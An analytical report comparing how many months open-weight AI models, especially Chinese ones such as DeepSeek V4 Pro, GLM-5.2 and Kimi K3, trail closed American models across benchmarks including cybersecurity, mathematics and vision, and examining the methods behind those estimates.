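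Several known biases make the private lag look too long. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and has access to most of its problems. Closed developers receive the ARC puzzles through their own programming interfaces whenever somebody tests their models. To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups can have faults that lower the scores. Some of the open-weight scores for Humanity's Last Exam came from the models' developers, which could make the public lag look too short. Nobody has measured the size of these biases. Together they could explain part of a four-month difference, but probably not all of it, because they affect only some of the 17 benchmarks.

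### Why open-weight models do worse on private tests

One plausible explanation, according to both Epoch and the 17-benchmark study, is that developers train towards the public tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can do this without copying the questions, by building practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark and training the model on them. This raises the model's scores but may not improve its ability on other work as much.

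CAISI's tables are only limited evidence that DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro to public tests. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering test, and 44 per cent on PortBench, a private one. Tuning could explain that gap, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a similar one, scoring 73 and 41 per cent. If tuning had inflated V4 Pro's public score, it should have dropped further than GPT-5.4 mini on the private test. OpenAI may have tuned its model just as hard, but more likely PortBench is simply difficult for models of this strength.

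Public tests can show large gaps as well. ExploitBench and Cybench are public, as is CTF-Archive according to CAISI's July report, and the leading American models were far ahead on all three. Like PortBench, these tests require a model to work through many steps with tools, and an early mistake can ruin the result.

This suggests a second explanation, that private tests happen to cover different skills. In the 17-benchmark study, the public group is heavy on school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and coding, while the private group has research mathematics, visual puzzles, long stories and long tasks. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, which has the longest lag, are private. The researchers suspect that privacy is the cause, but the data would look the same if reasoning were the cause, and there are too few benchmarks to tell.

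Cloutier and colleagues' own results fit the second explanation better. They chose newer public tests of agents, partly to limit memorisation, and found that GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 six months after its release. CAISI also matched these two models, using a partly private test suite, so the public tests did not overstate the open-weight model's performance in this case.

They nevertheless disagree with the 17-benchmark study about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open-weight models need to catch the first leading closed model has halved with each new era of AI. In the reasoning era, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 caught o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But a trend across three eras depends heavily on which models are used to measure each one. The original R1 had already passed o1-preview on several of the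 other study's thresholds after 4.3 months, and using that figure instead would remove most of the improvement.

Distillation is the third explanation. A developer sends large numbers of requests to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to show that Chinese organisations do this with American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further and attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. (DeepSeek's technical report also describes distillation, but there the teachers are specialist models that DeepSeek trained itself.)

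Distillation could well explain why the lag is so short, but it is less clear why it should make a model worse on private tests in particular. A model trained on another's answers will do best on requests like the ones its developer sent. If those requests resembled public benchmarks, the result would be the same as training towards the tests. If they covered a wide range of work, the public and private scores should rise together. Lambert thinks the focus on distillation leads people to overlook the practice tasks that Chinese developers buy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) single out distillation for another reason in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They want to know how Chinese developers would fare if American ones slowed down, and distillation is a source of progress that American companies could do something about.

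On current evidence, the type and difficulty of the task explain most of the pattern in CAISI's results. Training towards public tests probably contributes too. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give the same models public and private tests of the same skill at the same difficulty.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and it is grading foreign rivals of American companies. The Hacker News user ollin, commenting under enraged_camel's *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, noted that American models did best on tests only the US government could run, and would not be surprised if a Chinese agency reached the opposite conclusion. This can happen without anyone falsifying results, because agent tests are full of small technical faults, and an examiner who looks harder for them when a familiar model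 fails will bias the result in that model's favor.

CAISI has taken some precautions. It fixed the suite in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to rule out errors in its set-up. It ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. This suggests that the agency was not trying to make Chinese models look bad. It has also published results that favour them. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to hijack it better than the other open-weight models tested.

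In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) make more specific objections to the three tests that produce the gap.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive and used the statistical model to estimate the rest, which is a real weakness because the test carries a fifth of the weight. The estimate of 32 per cent is still believable, since GLM-5.2 later scored 39 per cent. Even if V4 Pro had equalled Opus 4.6's 46 per cent, its deficit in the weighted average would have shrunk only from about 8 points to about 5.

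CAISI scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official method, which lowers the American scores too. A reader of the 17-benchmark study points out that Opus 4.6 scores about 69 per cent officially and 63 per cent in CAISI's tests, while GPT-5.5 scores 85 and 79. If V4 Pro lost a similar amount, the gap between it and the American models is unaffected.

PortBench is the hardest test to defend, because outsiders can't inspect it. CAISI promised a detailed description in May, but its July report contains only a few lines. A held-out test has to stay secret to be useful, but CAISI could let another country's institute run it. The secrecy is also slightly uneven, because CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers and reaches American ones through cloud services, so the questions leave its servers only when it tests an American model. There is no sign that any company has exploited this.

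Brand and Lambert also object to the software around the models. CAISI gives each model the same basic agent program and a fixed budget of text, while many customers use a product such as Claude Code, which the developer has trained its model to work with. They argue that CAISI's kind of test makes moving a program to another programming language look barely possible, although Bun, a large software project, had just moved from Zig to Rust. Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited* favors identical software for every model, because otherwise the comparison measures the product as well as the model. Both positions are reasonable. A company choosing a coding assistant cares about the product, but CAISI's approach is fairer for estimating how far behind a developer's models are, provided that the basic program holds all models back equally, which nobody has tested.

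Better software might even lengthen the lag, if American companies have put more work into it. Brand thinks the best open-weight models are closer to the closed ones in real use than the benchmarks show, while Lambert thinks they are further behind.

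## Gaps measured within one field: cybersecurity, mathematics and vision

A general index combines many skills, so a model can be close to the leaders overall and far behind them in one kind of work. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, scored within about two points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months earlier, on Epoch's general index. But METR found that Qwen did slightly worse on long software tasks than the original GPT-4, which was released 18 months before it. The test set-up may explain part of that result, because METR reached Qwen through an unreliable service and thought it might have done better with a larger text budget.

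Newer models don't show such extreme differences. In cybersecurity, software work and vision, most estimates put open-weight models four to eight months behind. Much of the difference between this range and Epoch's general figure of four months for spring 2026 disappears when the dates and counting rules match.

### Cybersecurity: one model, two lags

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity, partly because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

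AISI tested models on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill, at levels from a technically minded novice to an expert with more than ten years' experience. It also used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The range for which AISI published detailed results has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Lag | Result on the range | Lag |
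|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | As far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

The seven-month end of AISI's estimate comes from GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leaders in cybersecurity when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on this test is therefore probably longer than seven months.

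The two lags differ partly because steps on a range depend on each other. A model that can't do one of the 70 narrow tasks loses a seventieth of the marks, but a model that gets stuck early on a range never reaches the later steps. Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. Suppose one model completes each step 98 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent. Without retries, the first would complete all 32 steps 52 per cent of the time and the second 19 per cent. Real models can retry, which weakens the effect.

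GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this whether the model lacked a particular security skill or lost track of a long plan.

The difference between four and seven months is also smaller than it seems. A lag measured by matching models can only jump from one release to the next, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are consecutive releases about ten weeks apart. If GLM-5.2 had completed a few more steps on the range, its lag there could have fallen to four months. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. CAISI also found that Opus 4.6 was the closest match for GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity.

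AISI didn't tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. On the narrow tasks, a larger text budget didn't change which closed models performed most like them.

### The jump in April 2026

Neither of GLM-5.2's lags measures how long open-weight models would need to match the closed models of June. Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large gains in cybersecurity in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would reach the level of Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its release.

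An open-weight model may have come close much sooner. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in how people see the risks of open ones. They report that both models can build complete software exploits without human help, though this doesn't mean that the models are equally good at it.

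Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3 is less striking, with Lee and Barry placing it in October level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The model was available by 17 September, when CAISI published a test of it. If the lag is counted from the model's release, GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of mid-March at the latest, about three weeks before Mythos Preview.

### How Epoch builds the Cyber ECI

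Lee and Barry used the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch's index for cybersecurity. The general index includes almost no tests in this field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the researchers add them:

1. They add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general collection and fit everything together, which gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope.
2. They hold those difficulties and slopes fixed and estimate each model's capability again, this time from its cybersecurity results alone.
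3. They stretch the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, as on the general index.

The first step uses the general tests to help place the cybersecurity tests on a common scale. In the second step, the general tests no longer count directly, so a model that is good at everything except cybersecurity gets a low score. Epoch's indices for mathematics and software engineering skip the first step because the general index already has enough benchmarks in those fields.

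The third step makes the points hard to interpret because it gives every field the same two fixed scores. Progress in cybersecurity will therefore look about as fast as general progress even if it was much faster. Epoch warns against using these indices to compare long-term progress between fields. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem, because stretching the scale changes the open-weight and closed scores together but not the dates.

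The index also defines "cyber" fairly narrowly. Its first version, from June, used about fifteen benchmarks. Most test whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and only one was explicitly about defence. Epoch AI found no test still hard enough for the best models that measured the ability to find weaknesses in source code.

The Cyber ECI is not independent of AISI's work either. The June version included two of AISI's ranges and its narrow tasks, which were entered as four separate benchmarks. Agreement between Epoch and AISI is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had used different tests.

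A third estimate comes from Lyptus Research, which measured the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models trailed by about 5.7 months in this study of 291 tasks. The newsletter *Import AI 452* identifies the open-weight model behind the figure as GLM-5, from February 2026.

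The study also found that the length of tasks leading closed models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. GLM-5's lag was the same size, so those models could handle tasks about twice as long as it could. But GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers raised its token budget from two million to ten million. That gain equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate. If open-weight models gain less from a larger budget, the lag would be longer for users who can afford one.

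### Long software tasks

METR's time horizons work the same way as the Lyptus figures, but mainly cover software engineering and machine learning, with some cybersecurity. In June 2025, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024. It also published the scores and release dates, so we can calculate the lag more precisely.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert 31 minutes. OpenAI's o1, the first closed model to pass that mark, had reached 39 minutes in December 2024, so R1 was 5.7 months behind. On Epoch's general index, o1 was also the first closed model to score above this version of R1, and the lag was similar, at just over five months.

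The calculation has a wide margin of error. METR's interval for R1 runs from 13 to 64 minutes. Closed models passed 13 minutes about 11 months before R1 came out and 64 minutes only six weeks before. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because a task suite that was unusually easy or hard for one model would often be so for others too.

The lag is longer under the stricter standard of an 80 per cent chance of success. R1's horizon then drops to 3.8 minutes, a level closed models had passed eight and a half months earlier. This fits AISI's finding that open-weight models do worse on tasks that require a long chain of correct steps. This is only weak support, though, because DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version had a longer 80 per cent horizon than the newer R1, which suggests that these figures are noisy.

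METR added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* gives the model's time horizon as 58 minutes, slightly longer than the 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February. The first closed models with clearly longer horizons were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April, so the lag is about seven months.

The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows no open-weight models added between December 2025 and May 2026. Testing an open-weight model takes extra work because METR must first find a suitable hosting company. Comparisons at the frontier have also become harder. METR considers its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, note that capabilities relevant to AI research are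 getting harder to measure.

### Mathematics and vision

In mathematics, the lag depends heavily on how hard the problems are. On CAISI's school competition problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored too closely to give a useful estimate of the lag. FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of much harder and mostly unpublished problems, leaves more room for scores to differ. *How far behind are open models?* found a combined lag of eight to ten months in May 2026 across eight private benchmarks, including FrontierMath and its hardest section, Tier 4, as two of the eight.

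That figure covers more than mathematics, and luck may make it slightly too long. The first model to reach a given score has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because benchmark operators usually test more closed models than open ones. However, Epoch runs FrontierMath itself, so developers can't choose which of their results to report.

Epoch AI's vision benchmark tests how well models reason about furniture assembly. *RIP classic benchmarks* traces the idea to a staff outing where the team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture. They gave AI models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appeared. The full benchmark uses 60 photos from three furniture builds.

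In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that scores had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If scores rose steadily, a seven-month lag equals about 36 percentage points, a gap most users would notice. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 60 photos. If each photo counts as one question, chance alone could easily move a mid-range score by six points, which is more than a month of progress at that rate.

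### Are these lags longer than the general one?

The last column of this table gives a general lag from about the same time, using the same model where possible.

| Field and test | Open-weight model | How the lag is counted | Lag in the field | General lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, METR | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | First closed model with a longer time horizon | 5.7 months | 5.3 months (Epoch) |
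| Software, METR | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | First closed model with a clearly longer time horizon | About 7 months | – |
| Cybersecurity, Lyptus | GLM-5 (February 2026) | Time horizons | 5.7 months | 4 or 6 months (Epoch average) |
| Private tests, including FrontierMath | Several (to May 2026) | Time between first closed and first open model at each score | 8 to 10 months | 4 or 6 months (Epoch average) |
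| Cybersecurity, AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closest closed model | 4 to 7 months | 6 months (CAISI) |
| Vision, furniture assembly | Best open-weight models (September 2026) | Benchmark scores | About 7 months | About 6 months (Epoch) |
| Cybersecurity, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 (September 2026) | Fitted index | 6 to 7 months | About 6 months (Epoch) |

Epoch's two averages for spring 2026 come from its lenient and strict catch-up rules. The September figures are rough estimates based on Kimi K3, which was about six months behind on Epoch's general index that month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' general index, so six months is a reasonable guess for GLM-5.3 too.

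By this measure, GLM-5.3 is about as far behind in cybersecurity as it is in general. Comparing its six-to-seven-month cybersecurity lag with Epoch's four-month figure from May would misleadingly suggest that cybersecurity is a special weakness. The vision lag is at most slightly longer than the general one. Only the private benchmarks show a clearly longer lag, but they also differ from the public ones in subject and difficulty.

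Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how researchers choose what to measure. AISI studies cybersecurity because falling behind or catching up there has serious consequences. Epoch was looking for tests that the best models couldn't yet master, and it chose furniture assembly because it believed AI was weaker at visual and spatial reasoning than at reasoning about text. Researchers have less reason to publish a separate lag estimate for school mathematics, where hardly any gap remains.

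Dborin's average gap of just under five months is less affected by this problem because the 18 measures it covers include skills in which open-weight models had nearly caught up.

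## Kimi K3, July 2026: one model and the claim that China had caught up

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Days later Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, released a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Fedasiuk wrote that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag was out of date and that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

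Artificial Analysis' index supports this claim, because American models had passed K3's score only five weeks earlier. Other measures put K3 anywhere from first in the world to at least seven months behind. The lags in this table are counted from the release of the first American model known to have scored higher.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | American model for comparison | Lag on 16 July |
|---|---|---|---|
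| Arena, front-end code | 1,679 (first place) | Claude Fable 5, lower | None |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | 57.1 | Claude Fable 5 (9 June), 59.9 | 1.2 months |
| ExploitBench | 32% | Mythos Preview (7 April), 57% | At least 3.3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), 158.6 | 4.4 months |
| Arena, text | 1,488 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February), 1,503 | At least 5.3 months |
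| FrontierMath | – | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025), higher | At least 7 months |

### Moonshot's own benchmarks

Moonshot AI claimed less for K3 than the headlines suggested. Its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), said the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with "a noticeable gap in user experience". Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Moonshot, K3 had performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol, but the announcement uses those words only about one test, in which each model had up to 24 hours to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips.

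Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30 of them. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

The win count makes K3 look stronger against Fable 5 than it was, because most of its 12 wins were narrow. Two of the 35 results are chess-style ratings, and Fable 5 led on both. On the other 33 benchmarks, K3 had three wins and 16 losses by more than two points.

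The test set-up probably also helped K3 a little. Three of the benchmarks are Moonshot's own, and K3 beat Fable 5 on two of them. When Fable 5 refused a request under Anthropic's usage policy, the software passed it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so some of Fable 5's scores partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance. Moonshot often ran K3 in its own agent program, KimiCode, but this seems to have made little difference. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5 with KimiCode and 67.3 with a more basic program.

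The choice of benchmarks matters more. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks test vision or agentic work, and none tests cybersecurity, long documents or advanced mathematics. K3 did worst on hard knowledge questions. It scored 43.5 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, nearly ten points behind Fable 5 and six behind Opus 4.8.

### Where "a matter of weeks" comes from

*Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), the newspaper account of Fedasiuk's report, repeats the phrase "a matter of weeks" without a measurement to support it. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* does the same, but adds two results that also suggest a small gap: K3's high rank on Artificial Analysis' index and its lead over American models on Arena's front-end leaderboard.

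Of these, only the index gives a lag in weeks. K3 scored 57.1 points, between Opus 4.8, which scored 56 and was released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, which scored 59.9 and was released 37 days earlier. These gaps give scaling01's range for the index, 1.2 to 1.6 months. K3 was also a large improvement on earlier Chinese models. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, scored 51 points and was only a month old.

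However, an American model can wait five weeks or more for release. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Duncan's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reported that American officials had also delayed the public release of the newest American models by several weeks. "A matter of weeks" is therefore a reasonable description of the gap between published models on one index, but the report's title made a stronger claim.

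Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made the strongest version of the claim. It relied on Arena, where K3 had taken first place in front-end coding, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, no open-weight model had led that leaderboard before. This was a real achievement in a narrow field, since voters on the leaderboard compare web pages they can see and try out.

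Axios also noted that K3 was ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, but The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* observed that K3 ranked considerably lower for text than for front-end code. In the autumn, after more votes had come in, K3's text score was 15 points below that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. K3 could therefore be ahead of Anthropic's recent flagship on text and still be more than five months behind Anthropic.

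Fedasiuk told Duncan that if Chinese models kept improving at this rate, the race "will really be about deploying frontier capability not building it." Moonshot had trouble with deployment three days after the launch, when it stopped accepting new subscribers because it needed its computing capacity for existing customers.

### The replies: three to six months

scaling01's main objection to the Artificial Analysis index is that agent tests and short coding tasks make up 58 per cent of it. These are the skills that K3 was best at. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's for general capability, but Epoch had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 estimated the score in two ways.

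The first estimate, 158.3, came from a formula for converting Artificial Analysis scores into ECI scores, fitted to models that had both. Then Epoch published some early test results for K3, and scaling01 combined them with Moonshot's figures to calculate an ECI score directly. The result was 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. scaling01 trusted this second estimate more and called the first a bit pointless. Epoch's September score of 157.3 was within the second estimate's interval but closer to the first estimate.

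The revision didn't change the lag, because no American model had set a record between K3's two scores, 155.5 and 157.3. At either score, K3 was behind GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier. This comparison puts K3 at a slight disadvantage, because the Pro version uses more computing than the standard GPT-5.4. On Artificial Analysis' index, the standard version scored about 51 points, six fewer than K3. Without GPT-5.4 Pro in Epoch's data, K3's lag could be as short as 2.8 months. Some of the disagreement between the two indices may therefore come from which versions of the American models they rank.

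The rest comes from real differences in what K3 could do. On FrontierMath, Epoch found K3 still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

scaling01 also fitted trend lines to the American and Chinese frontiers. The lines were 2.9 months apart on Artificial Analysis' index and 6.1 months apart on Epoch's. Both figures are longer than K3's own lag because K3 was ahead of the Chinese trend, and only later releases could show whether the trend itself had changed. Extended into the future, the lines have China overtaking the United States in late 2027 on the first index and never on the second. It is hard to put much weight on either forecast when the choice of index can reverse it.

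Other estimates were less formal. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert thought that K3 had cut the lag to three to five months, down from a disputed earlier figure of six to nine. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the lag at four months or more, with a best guess of six. He expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice, partly because all of its scores came from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses far more text than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

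That objection is weaker when effort is measured in money. Artificial Analysis, as the software developer Willison quotes it, found that K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Whatever K3 used in extra text, it did not cost more to run than the American models it was competing with. (It was hardly cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol either, although much of the press coverage was about price.)

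scaling01 overreaches in arguing that the true gap was larger still. The argument is that American companies were holding back their best models and that their more thorough safety testing could add another month. This may be right, but scaling01 has no measurement of either effect. A comparison that includes unreleased American models should also include unreleased Chinese ones, about which outsiders know even less.

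### The British and American cyber tests

AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3 on 23 July, a week after the launch. They tested it on the 32-step simulated attack that AISI had used for GLM-5.2 and on the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |
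| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws for which the model ran its own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

One month after GLM-5.2 came out, K3 had closed about a third of the gap between it and the best American models on the simulated attack. K3 completed the attack at least once, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests. But when attacking Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious stage of the attack, while the best American models did so for about half of the flaws.

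UK AISI and CAISI did not convert the result into months, but CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 provides a lower limit for the lag. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench in that report, so an American model had passed K3's 32 per cent by 7 April at the latest, 3.3 months before K3 came out. The two reports may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one and 24 per cent in the other, but a difference of that size would not close the gap between K3 and Mythos Preview.

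These results are good evidence against parity in cybersecurity but provide little evidence about other fields. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. The American models ran without their usual safeguards, as in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2.

### Did near-parity last?

On Artificial Analysis' older tests, it lasted for about three months. K3 had been 2.8 points behind Fable 5 in July. In late October, just before version 5 of the index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models in the meantime. (Artificial Analysis had changed some of the tests by then, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable.)

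In version 5 of the index, the gap grew to 12 points, between Claude Opus 5.5 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. About a quarter of that gap came from a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark on which K3 had trailed Fable 5 by nearly ten points in Moonshot's own table. At least part of the larger gap was therefore due to a weakness that K3 had already shown in July, when the index gave it less weight.

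On Epoch's index, the American lead over K3 grew earlier, from 5 points on 1 September to at least 9 in October. By 5 December, American models had been ahead of K3's level for nine months, which is the lag of K3 itself. China's lag is presumably shorter because of K3.1 Pro.

The lead also changed on Arena's front-end leaderboard, the basis for the boldest headlines. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 was 73 points ahead of the best Chinese model there.

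In July scaling01 predicted that nobody would be talking about China catching up once GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 were out. Epoch's scores support the prediction, but Artificial Analysis' scores did so only after the tests changed, and the talk continued. In September Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". If that is a percentage difference in Arena ratings, like the AI Index's figure, it was not the lowest, because the AI Index gives 0.4 per cent for February 2025.

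Other Chinese developers reached K3's level quickly, but none clearly passed it before Moonshot did. GLM-5.3 tied with K3 on Artificial Analysis' index, and Qwen3.8-Max settled 4 points below K3 in Arena's text ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 points on version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index, 14 fewer than K3.1 Pro. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees China's strength in its dozens of capable developers, compared with three American leaders. This differs from Fedasiuk's claim, because having several companies at the same level makes China less dependent on any one of them but doesn't bring its best model closer to the American frontier.

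The distillation dispute bears on whether China could keep up if American companies cut off access to their models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, reports that Anthropic had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot by February, and that the White House accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Fable. Fedasiuk expects that stopping such copying would slow Chinese progress but not end it, because Moonshot and DeepSeek also do serious research of their own. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a company with good reason to blame distillation, said distillation could not explain K3's performance.

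In the July coverage, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Duncan that a Chinese open-weight model would be "on par with Mythos" in cybersecurity by the end of the year. GLM-5.3 is the nearest candidate so far, since it can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview can. Z.ai had released it by the time Fedasiuk discussed it on the podcast Faster, Please! in mid-August. But if GLM-5.3 trailed closed models at release by the six to seven months that Epoch estimates for cybersecurity, it matches those of mid-February at the latest, about seven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

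## How much each choice of method moves the estimate

The choice of tests moves the estimates most. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis' tests and about eight months behind on CAISI's. The same table of scores can put Kimi K2.6 four months behind or more than eight, depending on how one calculates the lag. The day of measurement, the period averaged and the list of models each move some estimates by two months or more.

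### The same models on different tests

Three indices scored both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so we can hold the model fixed and change only the yardstick.

| Yardstick | DeepSeek V4 Pro (24 April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | 2.2 months (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) |
| CAISI | 8 months (GPT-5) | 6 months (GPT-5.2) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 8.5 months (GPT-5) | 6.9 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |

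The first row comes from yaroslavvb, and the last applies the same rule to Epoch AI's September scores. Both rows count from the first closed model with an equal or higher score, so that rule can't explain why they differ.

The two estimates of V4 Pro's lag differ by more than six months. About half of that difference comes from V4 Pro's own score, which is level with Claude Sonnet 4.6's on Artificial Analysis' index but 2.9 points lower on Epoch's. The other half comes from when closed models reached Sonnet 4.6's level. In yaroslavvb's data, Sonnet 4.6 was the first closed model to reach V4 Pro's level, in February 2026. On Epoch's index, Gemini 3 Pro passed Sonnet 4.6's level in November 2025, so V4 Pro's lag would have been 5.2 months even if it had equalled Sonnet 4.6 there.

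Version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis' index therefore seems to rate the closed models of late 2025 lower than Epoch's index does. A likely reason is that version 4.1 uses harder agent tests, which the firm introduced in June 2026. Closed models improved very quickly on such tasks that spring, so the new tests put the older ones further behind, and closed models appear to have passed a given level later.

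For GLM-5.2, the whole difference comes from the model's own score, which matches GPT-5.4's on one index and is 4.5 points below it on the other. Some of its strength on Artificial Analysis' index came from the office-document tasks in GDPval-AA, where it nearly equalled GPT-5.5. CAISI does not test office work.

Artificial Analysis' index is the outlier of the three, with shorter lags than CAISI's or Epoch's. Epoch's lags for both models are slightly longer than CAISI's, even though Epoch can't run PortBench, the test that outsiders can't inspect, and has almost no cybersecurity in its general index. CAISI's longer lags therefore don't seem to come from PortBench or its cybersecurity tests. For GLM-5.2, cybersecurity even shortens CAISI's overall lag, because CAISI found the model only four months behind in that field.

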